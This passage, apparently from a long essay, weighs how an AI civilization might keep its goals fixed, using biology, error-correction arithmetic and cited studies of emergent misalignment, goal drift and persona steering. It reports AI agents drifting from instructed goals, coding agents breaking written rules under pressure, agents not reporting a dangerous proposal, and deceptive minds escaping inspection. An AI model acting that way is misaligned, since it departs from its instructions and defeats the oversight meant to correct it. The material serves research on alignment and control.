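Stopping training early can partly separate the skill from the misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and looked for the last copy whose conduct was not yet significantly worse. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, these copies had learned an average of 93% of the skill of writing insecure code. Five had learned at least 90%, and the other two 75% and 87%. The researchers couldn't save such copies of GPT-4o, but training it with much smaller steps removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill.

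A model may change without showing it, though. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad conduct, the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one, while the early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did not. The hidden change in Qwen3-235B resembles cryptic variation. Zhang and colleagues had less success separating skill from conduct. They varied the training schedule but found no convincing run that learned the narrow task equally well and kept better conduct.

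Another approach changes what training penalizes. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) mentions work by Soligo and colleagues that adds a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs, to steer training toward a way of learning the task without broad misalignment. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) protects skills while conduct changes. It uses small datasets on reasoning, coding and truthfulness to estimate which directions in the weights matter for general ability, and keeps safety training away from them. A civilization with fixed goals would instead need to protect its goals while its skills change.

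In 2025, Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering, a method that targets character traits directly. It uses persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) or hallucination (making things up). If the training examples would make a model more sycophantic, researchers add the sycophancy vector to the activations during training so that the weights don't have to change to produce the trait. They remove the vector after training. In follow-up work, Chen and Arditi recommended this method because it preserved scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

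Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested preventative steering on three Llama and Qwen models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. For a given trait, changing the steering strength moved MMLU scores by no more than about two points. But steering did not fully prevent the traits. Training on examples of sycophancy or hallucination raised the score for that trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. With the strongest steering, sycophancy was still 28%, 60% and 76% in the three models, and hallucination stayed at or above 70%.

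Steering also unintentionally changed how often the models refused harmful requests. Steering against hallucination made them refuse more often, and steering against sycophancy had small effects that differed between models and tests. So these two traits were fairly independent of general ability but were linked to other behavior. Each result comes from a single run. The training examples were also meant to instil the trait, so the experiment shows that steering preserves existing knowledge, but not whether a model could learn a useful new skill while being steered.

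### Goals that come from instructions

A deployed model usually gets its goal from written instructions, and it can drift from that goal without any change to its weights. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximize profit or to minimize carbon emissions. They then pressured the models with emails and news articles that favored the other goal, but never ordered them to switch. The drift score was how much this pressure lowered the share of the budget that a model put into stocks suited to its assigned goal, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

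When the models were given a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Telling the models to pursue only that goal and ignore the other one reduced drift considerably.

In a harder version, Arike and colleagues told the models to pursue profit for a while as a means of reducing emissions later, and then to switch back. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch, although in the hardest conditions it was sometimes slow to sell old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters of pursuing profit. The researchers also asked the models at the end what their goal was, which is as close as any of these experiments comes to measuring a goal. Models with higher drift scores more often named the wrong one.

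Drift mostly fell when the researchers replaced the profit phase with equally long filler, so the length of the text was not the main cause. Drift rose when they filled the models' past replies with nonsense, which suggests that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

Newer models drift much less under the original pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and saw practically no drift over 30 quarters. They then had each model take over a run partway through, after GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across these tests.

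Some of this looks more like poor execution than a changed goal. Several models named the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. GPT-5-mini did not fully follow its goal under one set of instructions, but it did when told explicitly that the goal applied to the whole budget, including existing stocks.

The opposite failure also occurred when Menon and colleagues rewrote the instructions after 15 quarters to set the other goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one. The record of past behaviour can therefore act as a second form of inheritance alongside the weights. It can pass a predecessor's drift to a model whose own weights haven't changed, and it can preserve a goal that is no longer in the instructions.

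### Networks that stop learning

A mind that must keep finding new methods also has to remain able to learn. Networks that train for a long time on changing tasks can lose this ability, called plasticity, a problem that Dohare and colleagues drew attention to in 2024. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), a forerunner of that work, trained networks on thousands of image-recognition tasks in sequence and found that the loss could be severe. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reported the same problem in two standard methods for learning by trial and error. Changing the function that sets each unit's response to its input reduced the loss of plasticity, but did not let the networks make good use of past experience.

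Researchers have since looked for causes and remedies. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites work on several possible causes, including units that go dormant and changes in the curvature of the loss. According to *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), networks whose units respond in proportion to their input keep their plasticity. But these networks can represent only linear relationships, so the paper looks for a compromise between them and ordinary networks.

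These experiments measured learning in image classifiers and trial-and-error learners. They did not measure goals or test language models. They still give reason to doubt that a mind that can no longer learn will at least keep what it has. Networks that learn one task after another also tend to forget the earlier ones, so a network can lose old abilities while getting worse at acquiring new ones. Restoring a copy from before the long training would bring back the network's ability to learn but lose everything it had learned since.

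## AI minds with exactly copied goals

Training a model in a skill can also change how it acts, and a long record of past behaviour can make it stray from its instructions. A civilization of AI minds could guard against both by keeping an exact copy of its goals and returning to it for every important decision. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that this could keep a civilization's goals stable for millions of years. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

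A written goal would not be enough, because it leaves gaps. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about the moral problems that new technologies have raised, and they recorded too few of their views for anyone to work out the answers. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing whole minds that can interpret the goal. Such a mind could be a copy of a human brain run as software, if engineers learn to do that, or an AI that has spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the people whose goal it is meant to preserve. When a new situation arose, the AI-run institution in charge would start this mind from its stored state, tell it the relevant facts and ask for a judgment. The mind would have had no experiences since it was stored that could have changed its goals.

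Finnveden and colleagues think the institution could pursue its goal for at least millions of years and perhaps for trillions. This would require most of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. Someone would also have to find out how to give an AI the intended goal, which nobody can yet do reliably. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that all this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is.

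They consider information storage and defence against disasters and rivals fairly solid. They cannot identify and rule out every source of drift, so they are less sure that the AI systems would stay loyal. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because they think a civilization could achieve this by stagnating completely. A civilization that also wants better methods can't rely on that argument.

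### Three copies and a majority vote

The storage depends on digital error correction. The simplest version keeps several copies of each digit, compares them at regular intervals and resets them all to the majority value.

Suppose there are three copies of a binary digit, and each has a probability p of changing during one period. The vote gives the wrong answer only if at least two copies have changed, which has the probability

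3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p².

If p is one in a million, this comes to about three in a trillion. A billion-digit file would pick up about 1,000 errors per period as a single copy, but about one error every 330 periods with three copies and a vote.

The result depends on repairing the copies every period. If nobody compared them for 1,000 periods, each copy of a digit would have about a 0.1% chance of being wrong by then, and the vote would fail for about three digits in a million. With repair after every period, the vote would fail for three digits in a billion over the same time.

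It also depends on the errors being independent. Suppose that once in a billion periods, a software fault changes the same digit in two copies at once. This is over 300 times as likely as two separate accidents, so it would cause nearly all the remaining errors. Adding more copies would not help if the fault affected them too. Finnveden and colleagues accept that error correction handles only small, separate hardware errors, and propose keeping further copies in distant places in case an earthquake or a meteor destroys a whole computer.

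In the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much storage this would take, and Finnveden estimated the amount needed to preserve a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) for a billion years. He started from a published failure rate for computer memory, about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day, and assumed daily repair. With a single copy, only 0.4% of the bits would last the billion years without an error. Three copies would leave a million or more errors in the file, while five would give a 99.99% chance of none. Keeping all five copies at each of five separate sites, in case one has an accident, brings the total to 25 times the original storage.

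Trammell wondered whether a civilization that used 96% of its storage for spare copies would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that it would need this level of protection only for a few crucial files, such as the minds of its main decision-makers. He added that random errors might weaken a civilization by splitting it into factions, much as cancer weakens a body.

The minds also have to run without errors. Engineers can guard against errors by splitting a computation into parts, running each part on several machines and passing on the most common result. To keep the overall error rate constant, the number of machines per operation has to grow only with the logarithm of the computation's length, so squaring the length doubles the number of machines needed per operation.

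### Fidelity without robustness

In biological terms, error correction raises copying fidelity. It does not increase mutational robustness, because a change that escapes correction does as much damage as it would in a system without error correction.

The three copies together are robust, since the vote still gives the right answer after any single change, but this robustness brings no new strings within reach. In the four-digit example, storing 0000 three times takes 12 digits. Of the 4,096 possible settings of those digits, 256 give 0000 after a majority vote, and single changes connect all 256. These settings form a neutral network, but it borders on only four other strings (1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001), the same four that a single copy of 0000 borders on. The copies resemble the identical spare proteins in *Degeneracy* in this way. Regular repair also removes the neutral variants before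 they can accumulate.

A lineage that copies its goal exactly builds up no hidden variety in that goal. Exact copying also would not make the goal more tolerant of change, however long it continued. Populations move towards robust genotypes only if mutants arise in each generation, so the stored goal would remain as fragile as its designers had made it. If an attacker or an undetected fault altered the file, there would be no reason to expect the altered goal to have similar effects to the original.

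The lack of variety in an exactly copied goal does no harm to the goal itself. Any harm depends on what else the copying keeps from changing. *Weak point in most important century lock in*, an essay by Karnofsky, describes error correction as keeping copies that can be used to reverse any change, whatever its cause. Doing this to a whole mind would undo useful learning along with the errors, but it would not affect the search for new methods if it were done only to a goal stored apart from everything that learns.

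Formation Research, a group that studies the risks of lock-in, agrees that error correction could preserve values perfectly, and considers this dangerous if the values are bad. It proposes, among other things, reintroducing errors by adding random noise to an AI's weights while it runs. The group expects this would usually make the AI less capable too, and says the errors would have to be confined to the behaviour one wants to disrupt. The bacteria that lost a DNA repair gene had the same problem, because their mutation rate rose in every gene. If engineers could disrupt a goal with noise without damaging the AI's skills, the goal and the skills would already be separate enough for engineers to freeze the goal and let the skills change.

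Formation Research also suggests regular restarts, which can interrupt an AI's control over its surroundings and give others a chance to intervene. Finnveden and colleagues recommend restarts for the opposite purpose, because a restart that restores the stored goal also removes any drift away from it.

### A separate file for values

Finnveden and colleagues consider whether an AI's goals would be cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking. If they were, for example as an explicit formula that scores outcomes, the AI could learn new facts and rules of thumb without any change to its values. But humans, the only example of general intelligence available to them, seem to store their values across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. AI minds have to keep learning to remain competent, and if they store their values the way humans seem to, new experiences might occasionally shift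 those values.

In the online discussion in January 2023, Jim Buhler suggested that if goals are cleanly separate, lock-in is the default and no elaborate institution is needed to maintain it. Finnveden largely agreed. He said that one could then store the "values-file" with enough copies and error correction, and most of the report's chapter on the stability of goals would be irrelevant. He had mostly been imagining goals that are not cleanly separate.

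Exact copying doesn't reduce innovation if goals and methods share no parts, but the proposal mostly does not assume this. If they do share parts, freezing the goal rules out some methods, as in the earlier example where 16 of 64 remained. Evidence from present models suggests some sharing, since safe conduct and usefulness proved hard to separate in their weights. That doesn't rule out a different design that stores the goal in its own file.

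Without a separate file, Finnveden and colleagues rely on resets, tests and supervision. An AI that does routine work can return to a well-tested state so often that it has little time to drift. Research is harder, because an AI doing research has to learn. For each skill a field requires, they suggest finding the smallest change to a trusted AI that provides that skill, then testing the changed AI thoroughly. The research AI would think about its topic for a long time, while copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve every insight and design.

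In biological terms this is purging by phenotype, which preserves much more variety than exact copying of the whole mind would. But it separates sound designs from flawed ones only as well as the supervisors can judge them. They might reject a sound design because they knew too little to understand it, and the most original designs would be the most likely to be rejected for this reason.

Better AI is a particular problem because it is both a new method and a possible threat to the goal. A tester can most easily foresee the tricks of a mind no more capable than itself. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution could guarantee this by never improving its AI. If it wanted stronger systems, it could make each one only slightly more capable than the last and assign several fast testers to check each new system's decisions. They add that an institution might depend on a less effective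 kind of AI because its goals were more stable. The institution might then have to stop anyone from developing a more effective kind, although they think it fairly likely that this problem would not arise.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a chain of successors in which each system helps build the next only if the next will keep the same guarantee. Steering AI behaviour reliably is already difficult, and according to the paper, making the result last for many generations will probably be even harder. If each handover preserves the goal with a probability of 99.9%, the chance that 1,000 consecutive handovers all preserve it is about 37%. Comparing every new system with the stored original, instead of with its immediate predecessor, would prevent small deviations from accumulating, but the original would then have to judge minds far more capable than itself.

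### The same text, read differently

A mind that keeps learning would still have to interpret even a perfectly preserved values-file. Suppose the file contains an instruction to protect human beings. If the civilization's members later meet people who have replaced most of their brains with machinery, they have to decide whether those people still count as human. Two groups with identical files could decide differently, and comparing the files would not reveal the disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes the risk that an AI repeatedly improving its own software will come to interpret its goals differently, with different consequences for people.

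The same text can have different effects, both in genes and in AI agents. An extra repeat in the bacterial gene *pflu0185* changed how the cell read DNA letters that had not changed. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents increasingly broke rules in their written instructions under pressure that appealed to values such as security, although the rules were still there.

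Finnveden and colleagues propose storing minds as an answer to this problem, because a stored mind preserves a way of interpreting the goal as well as its wording. But a mind stored long ago would have to learn a great deal before it could assess a changed world, and what it learned might change its values. Someone would also have to choose which facts to tell it, and different summaries could lead it to different verdicts.

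They suggest several grounds for suspecting that a mind has drifted. Its wishes may plainly contradict the original values. A less informed version of the mind, given a fair summary of its reasoning, may be confident that the mind has broken a rule it never wanted to break. Or its conclusions may depend on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments. To detect the last kind of drift, the institution could start many copies of the original mind, present the evidence to each in a different way and let them discuss the case.

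A vote among minds is less reliable than a vote among stored digits. If three judges each made independent mistakes in 10% of cases, the majority would be wrong in 2.8% of cases. Identical judges with the same information would all make the same mistakes, so the majority would still be wrong in 10%. Giving them different information makes their errors more independent, but it can't remove a fault that all of them had when they were stored.

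It is also unclear whether the original reading should last. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that people have repeatedly revised their understanding of human needs and values as they learned more. It concludes that an AI's goals should remain stable while the AI improves itself, but should also be able to adapt to new information. A judge restored to its original state would treat some of those revisions as drift. Finnveden and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that it may be good for an institution to resist every change except those from sources it endorses, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

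### Barring dangerous thoughts

Finnveden and colleagues say that a very cautious institution could refuse to consider any argument that regularly led the stored judges to abandon their values, or to disagree with no prospect of agreement. The institution could settle the matter at hand with a safe but inferior option, and build weak AI systems to recognize the argument and keep it away from everyone else. It could also avoid unnecessary philosophy altogether. These precautions might preserve values that would not withstand scrutiny.

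Wei Dai, a computer scientist, doubted in the online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* that such a filter could work. He imagined a civilization whose fixed goal is to create as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it exploits a widespread flaw in the civilization's reasoning, so the others accept it too. They keep the same stated goal but begin to produce something else. Dai did not see how anyone could design a filter that reliably caught all such arguments, since its designers might have the same flaw. Fixing one particular arrangement of matter as the goal would not solve the problem, because that arrangement might be flawed or far from the best.

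Finnveden answered that a civilization could manage it by being "unreasonably conservative". Most AIs would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything resembling ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. He guessed that a competent civilization that tried to reason correctly would probably succeed, given enough time, many reviewers and an open mind. He was more pessimistic about civilizations strongly attached to their current views, which are the ones most likely to want the filter.

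Dai then questioned whether it was possible to stop philosophy while continuing with technology, because new technology often raises philosophical questions, including how to use it safely. For example, a civilization that learned to copy minds would have to decide whether deleting a copy counts as killing someone. *AGI and Lock-in* states that purely technological progress does not seem very likely to cause drift. That may be true of inventions such as a better battery, but it is less convincing for those that change what a person is or what a mind can want, which may be among the most important.

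The filter would let some dangerous ideas through and block some harmless ones. Suppose a civilization considers a million new ideas, of which 1,000 would shift its values. A filter that is right 99% of the time would let through ten of the dangerous ideas and block about 10,000 harmless ones. A stricter filter would let through fewer dangerous ideas but block more harmless ones, including some that would have led to better methods. Extra copies can make errors in a stored digit arbitrarily rare, but extra copies of the filter wouldn't correct its mistakes, because they would all make the same ones.

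Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the surest way to avoid unfamiliar dilemmas is to halt technological progress too. There would be little left to learn and little reason for values to shift. But a civilization that stopped too early might never be able to leave Earth, and the expanding Sun will end life here in a few billion years. Dai argued that if the only workable way to keep a civilization's values fixed wasted 99% of what it could have achieved, knowing this would matter more than knowing that the method was technically possible.

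## Varied AI minds that share one goal

A civilization could run many minds that pursue the same goal but differ in weights, code or basic design, rather than many copies of one mind, which would share its blind spots. Such a population would be the closest AI counterpart to a neutral network. Nobody has built or simulated this kind of population, so what biology implies for it has to be inferred, and the numbers in the examples are invented.

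### Which numbers carry over

In 2010, Draghi and colleagues used five numbers to describe a population, three of which (q, K and P) concern a single phenotype. An AI mind has methods as well as a goal, so each of these three needs separate values for goals and methods.

| Number | Counterpart among AI minds | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| N, individuals | Minds running at one time | One software update can change every copy at once |
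| μ, mutation rate | Share of new copies whose weights or code differ from the original | Behaviour can change while weights and code stay the same |
| q, robustness | Share of changes that leave the goal (or method) intact | Tests observe conduct, from which goals have to be inferred |
| K, new phenotypes next to one genotype | Other goals (or methods) one change away from one build | "One change" has no natural size |
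| P, new phenotypes next to the whole network | Other goals (or methods) one change away from any of the builds | Nobody can list all possible goals or methods |

N and q apply fairly well to AI minds, but μ, the mutation rate, has no clear counterpart, because language models can drift without any change to their weights. *Agent Drift* (2026), a paper on groups of language models that work together, links such drift to a shared memory that feeds the models' earlier behaviour back to them. A civilization that counted only copying errors could therefore measure a mutation rate of zero while its minds were changing. Shared memory could also change many minds in the same way at once, whereas mutations in the biological model occur in one individual at a time.

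K has no clear counterpart either. An RNA sequence has a fixed number of neighbours, but a mind's weights can change by any amount and in any combination. If one step can be a complete redesign, K approaches P, the case in which neutral variety does not help.

The model assumes that all alternative phenotypes are lethal until the environment changes. This assumption fits a civilization that removes every mind with an altered goal better than it fits most organisms. But in the model, one of the alternatives later becomes the fittest, and the population adapts by switching to it. A civilization committed to its goal would count that switch as a failure, because it was trying to prevent its goal from changing.

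### More methods within reach

Suppose there are 100 possible methods, and each build is one change away from five of them, chosen at random. A thousand copies of one build still have only five new methods within reach. With n different builds, the expected number is

100 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ),

which is about 64 for 20 builds and 99 for 100 builds. If circumstances make one particular method necessary, the chance that some mind is one change away from it rises from 5% with a single build to 64% with 20.

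Real builds would probably overlap more than this, as related RNA sequences do, especially if they descended from the same model. It would then take more builds to reach the same number of methods, but a varied population would still have an advantage over a uniform one.

### More goals within reach

Robust phenotypes tend to be evolvable, meaning that many other phenotypes are one change away. If the robust phenotype is a goal, those other phenotypes are other goals, so this result doesn't show that robust goals would make a civilization inventive.

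In the toy map of sixteen strings, one red string borders one other phenotype, while the eight red strings together border seven. Suppose red is the goal, and each of a civilization's 800 minds undergoes one random change. If all 800 start as 0000, about 200 lose the goal, and all of those turn blue. If the civilization instead starts with 100 minds of each red string, about 200 still lose the goal, but only about 50 turn blue, and the other 150 are split among six other goals.

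In this map, variety makes changes of goal harder to anticipate but no more frequent. A test that detected only blue minds would find every altered mind in the uniform population but only a quarter of them in the varied one. A test of whether a mind was still red would work equally well in both, but it requires a reliable way to confirm that a mind has the right goal, which is harder than looking for known kinds of misconduct.

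If goals behaved like the DNA-binding phenotypes that Wei and Zhang studied, nearly every alternative goal might be one change away from at least one mind in a civilization with a few hundred builds.

A civilization can use varied methods without this danger if its goals and methods depend on different parts. In the version where the first digit alone determines the goal and the last two determine the method, the eight red strings together use all four methods but border only one other goal instead of seven.

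The safest builds would therefore differ in the parts that determine their methods and be alike in the parts that hold the goal. But if every build holds the goal in the same way, an attack or argument that changes one build's goal may work on all of them. Builds that hold the goal in different ways are less likely to fail together, though they may fail in more ways.

### The work of policing

A civilization that lets its minds vary has to find and remove those whose goals have changed. Let C be the number of copies made per round. The number of altered minds per round is

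C × μ × (1 − q).

If a million copies are made, one in a thousand has a change, and 99% of changes are harmless to the goal, then the expected number of changes that harm the goal is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 10.

The civilization could reduce this to one per round by copying ten times as accurately, or by making the goal robust enough to survive 99.9% of changes. More accurate copying would leave 99 harmless variants per round, while greater robustness would leave 999, so a civilization that wants varied minds would do better to make the goal more robust, if it knew how.

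Inspections do not have to be perfect. Suppose altered minds copy themselves as fast as the others, and each round of inspections catches a share d of them. The number that remain undetected settles at 10(1 − d)/d, which is about one mind if inspectors catch 90%, and 90 minds if they catch 10%. The danger is much greater if altered minds multiply faster than the others. If their numbers would otherwise grow by a factor g per round relative to the rest, policing contains them only if

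g(1 − d) < 1.

Inspectors who catch 90% of the altered minds each round can contain them even if they multiply almost tenfold per round. If inspectors catch only 10%, a relative growth of 12% per round is enough for the altered minds to spread.

These figures depend on an altered mind having the same chance of being caught at every inspection. One that hid its new goal might pass them all. A commenter on the online post *orthogonality is expensive* suggests that deleting AIs whenever they tried to do something misaligned could create evolutionary pressure towards friendliness, provided the AIs were not deceptive. If they were deceptive, deletion would presumably favour the best deceivers.

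Inspectors would also remove some sound minds by mistake. If they wrongly reject one sound mind in 1,000, they remove about 1,000 sound minds in each round to catch ten altered ones. They would probably make this mistake most often with unusual minds, which the civilization keeps for the sake of variety.

Policing has one advantage over exact copying, which is that it would favour builds whose goals survive most changes. With about a thousand changed minds per round, these builds would lose fewer successors to the inspectors and so become more common, much as populations evolve towards robust genotypes.

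The minds might also fail to police one another. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) documents a safety failure on Moltbook, a community of AI agents. Not all the agents supported a dangerous proposal at first, but later participants neither corrected nor reported it. The paper argues that safety inevitably erodes in a closed society of agents, but one such case is far from enough to establish that.

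Inspecting minds one at a time can also miss harm that no single mind intends. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that agents trained to be safe can still produce harmful results together, and that rare failures can accumulate across a society. For example, a thousand trading agents that each sell when prices fall could cause a crash, even though an inspector would find the intended goal in every one.

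### Several cultures or one

The economist Robin Hanson considers too little variety a danger in itself. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that individuals can easily vary songs and technology, but that norms and status markers are hard to vary among people who deal with one another. Improving these shared features takes selection among whole cultures, just as improving a feature shared by a whole species takes selection among species. By this reasoning, selection cannot improve the norms of a civilization that has only one set of them, however many minds it runs.

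Hanson thinks today's human cultures change quickly, face weak selection and are becoming more alike, so their norms may be drifting away from what helps them survive. He expects selection among digital minds to be much stronger. People could create these minds faster than the economy could grow, so unless regulation prevented it, wages would fall to subsistence level, and groups of minds could succumb to poverty or war. He is less sure how varied their cultures would be, because cheap communication would push the minds towards one culture, but different groups might handle the transition to AI in different ways.

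He also fears that humans will control digital minds so strictly that they cannot form separate cultures, which he calls a neglected cost of AI safety efforts. He would let their values change about as much as human values would have changed without digital minds.

Hanson's post contains no model or measurements, and he judges norms by whether they are adaptive. A civilization committed to its goal would not consider a more adaptive goal an improvement. But many norms, such as rules for sharing credit or settling disputes, are closer to methods than to goals, and groups of minds could try different rules while keeping the same goal. His argument is therefore a good reason to have several separate groups, but a weaker reason to let their goals differ. However, separate groups would be harder to police, and each might come to interpret the goal differently.

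A reader of the post argued that if it is hard to give a more capable mind the right goal, the first very capable AI will face the same difficulty with its own successors. It might then decide not to build any, which would protect its goal but slow the improvement of its methods.

### Whether one decision-maker could stay unified

A single authority could set the goal and direct the policing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" for a world with one decision-maker at the top. In a Palladium magazine essay, Wolf Tivy (2023) argues that no singleton can stay unified or keep its values, and gives three main reasons.

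The first is that successfully pursuing a value changes the world, which makes the value's concepts obsolete. Tivy's example is liberty, which he considers much less clear in America now than in the 18th century. AI minds would change the world faster, so they would outgrow their concepts sooner.

He also argues that any large system has to divide its work, and that the parts then compete. An army and an intelligence agency may agree on ultimate values but still fight over resources and influence. External enemies can force such parts to cooperate, but a singleton has none. This objection applies to varied minds that share one goal, because each could hold a perfect copy of the goal and still want more resources for its own method.

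Tivy's evidence comes from human minds and institutions. AI minds could perhaps read one another's goals or restore a colleague to an earlier state, which human officials cannot do. But a civilization that gave more computing power to its most successful minds would reward them for promoting their own methods, whatever their stated goal.

Finally, Tivy cites mathematical results that he calls suggestive, including Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what consistent formal systems can prove about themselves. These results rule out some general guarantees, but a civilization can still check whether two files match, and can prove facts about particular programs designed to be easy to check.

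A participant in the online debate *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable* disagrees with Tivy, arguing that an aligned AI could design a successor with enough error correction that its instances would almost never become corrupted. In this view, the successor could then take control of the world, and selection would no longer threaten it. This addresses copying errors, but not Tivy's objection that uncorrupted minds with different jobs may come into conflict.

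Tivy does not find the instability of singletons reassuring. He expects human extinction if AI with general intelligence works. He also says that the only systems known to have very stable values are those whose values come from their need to survive and spread, and that even these often fail.

### Whether selection favours some goals

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* defines the orthogonality thesis as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist that pursue any kind of goal. The strong form adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve its goal. The standard example is an extremely intelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

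In 2026, an author writing as lumpenspace challenged the usual conclusions from this on LessWrong, an online forum. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maker could exist, but argues that competition would be unlikely to leave one in charge. Such a mind would have to keep translating "paperclip" into its changing understanding of physics, and reject changes that would make its motives more adaptive. Rivals that valued intelligence and keeping their options open would not have to do either. An earlier post, *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point. The pencil may stay up for a long time, but once a slight disturbance tips it over, it will not right itself.

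Even a small disadvantage from having a fixed goal can matter in an open competition. If minds without a fixed goal multiply 1% faster per round, their numbers relative to the others grow about 21,000-fold in 1,000 rounds.

Critics on the forum replied that the thesis is about which minds can exist, and that nobody thinks all goals do equally well in competition. They also doubted that selection always favours more intelligence. Thinking uses energy, so simple machines that spread quickly might defeat more intelligent ones. One reader cited ants, which succeed without much intelligence. Lumpenspace answered that ants do not compete with humans for control, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

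Lumpenspace also argues, without relying on selection, that it is implausible that a mind clever enough to take over the world would fail to notice that its goal was an accident of training. A critic pointed out that the mind might notice and keep the goal anyway, as humans do when they learn that their values came from evolution.

Lumpenspace calls the possibility of a singleton the real crux, since a mind with a simple goal might win once and then suppress all competition. He replies that such a mind would still need great intelligence to repair itself, anticipate threats and "police [its] own descendants". But a mind can use intelligence for those tasks without making intelligence its ultimate goal.

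If altered minds multiply 1% faster than the others, the policing formula suggests that inspectors can contain them by removing slightly more than 1% of them per round. Selection for other goals within a civilization is therefore a serious threat only if the altered minds have a large advantage, they can hide, or the inspectors themselves change. Selection between civilizations is a greater threat, because a civilization that devotes many resources to policing may lose to rivals that do not.

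Lumpenspace names several findings that would count against his view. For example, capable models would keep their exact training targets while their understanding of the world changed greatly, or minds with narrow goals would regularly defeat minds that pursue intelligence. Experiments on goal drift have not tested this, because they did not let models with different goals compete over many generations.

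### Design and learning instead of blind mutation

AI minds can learn during their lives and design their successors, so results about blind mutation may not apply to them. Lo and Zhao trace an early version of this argument back to Farmer and Belin, who claimed in 1991 that artificial organisms would evolve far faster than living ones because they could pass on what they had learned and innovate by design.

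Lo and Zhao's own model supports much of the reply. In each generation, the world is in one of two states, the first with probability p. One action succeeds only in the first state and another only in the second. A lineage inherits the share f of its members that take the first action. It grows fastest in the long run if f = p, because some members then succeed in either state. Any other value of f reduces the average logarithm of its growth per generation by

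p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

Under natural selection alone, adaptation can take arbitrarily long when few individuals start with the best behaviour. Heritable learning removes this dependence on the starting population, because each lineage can improve its own behaviour. Agents that learn well enough adapt even faster if they also generate several variants of themselves and keep the best one. On the easiest problems, the gain in the rate of adaptation grows with the logarithm of the number of variants, so going from 10 variants to 100 helps about as much as going from 1 to 10. On hard problems, the gain approaches a limit as the number of variants grows.

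This weakens the case for a large stock of varied minds, since a mind that learns doesn't have to start one step away from a useful method. But the behaviour in Lo and Zhao's model is a single number, which can improve by small steps. If a new method works only once several parts are in place, a mind may not be able to learn it in small steps, and starting from many different builds could still help.

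Design also fails to help if the test of success is wrong. Suppose the best value of f is 0.8, but the test rewards values close to 0.6. A lineage that starts at 0.75 grows about 0.7% more slowly per generation than the best possible lineage. As its test score improves and it approaches 0.6, this loss rises to almost 9%. Lo and Zhao find that natural selection, which acts on actual results, can eventually correct the population's behaviour, but perhaps slowly. If a civilization's varied builds all used the same faulty test, protecting every mind from failure would remove even this correction.

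Tivy argues that some variation will have to remain blind. If a mind could predict which change was better, it could just make that change. When it can't, it has to create variants by guessing, perhaps even by random mutation, and see which succeed. He adds that mixing features of successful minds should work better than purely random changes, as sexual reproduction does in nature.

Those guesses do not always require different builds. Lo and Zhao describe OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that about 10,000 agents tried different formulations, shared their findings, and reached the proposed solution in about 88 hours. A civilization could get this kind of variety by giving identical minds different starting points, without adding new builds to police. However, the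 minds would still share any blind spot in their build.

Designed changes may also affect goals more than copying errors do, because they can alter many parts at once. If each change has an independent 1% chance of altering the goal, a mind with 100 changes has about a 63% chance of ending up with an altered goal, compared with 1% for a mind with a single change. Designers could avoid this added risk only where the goal and the new method depended on different parts.
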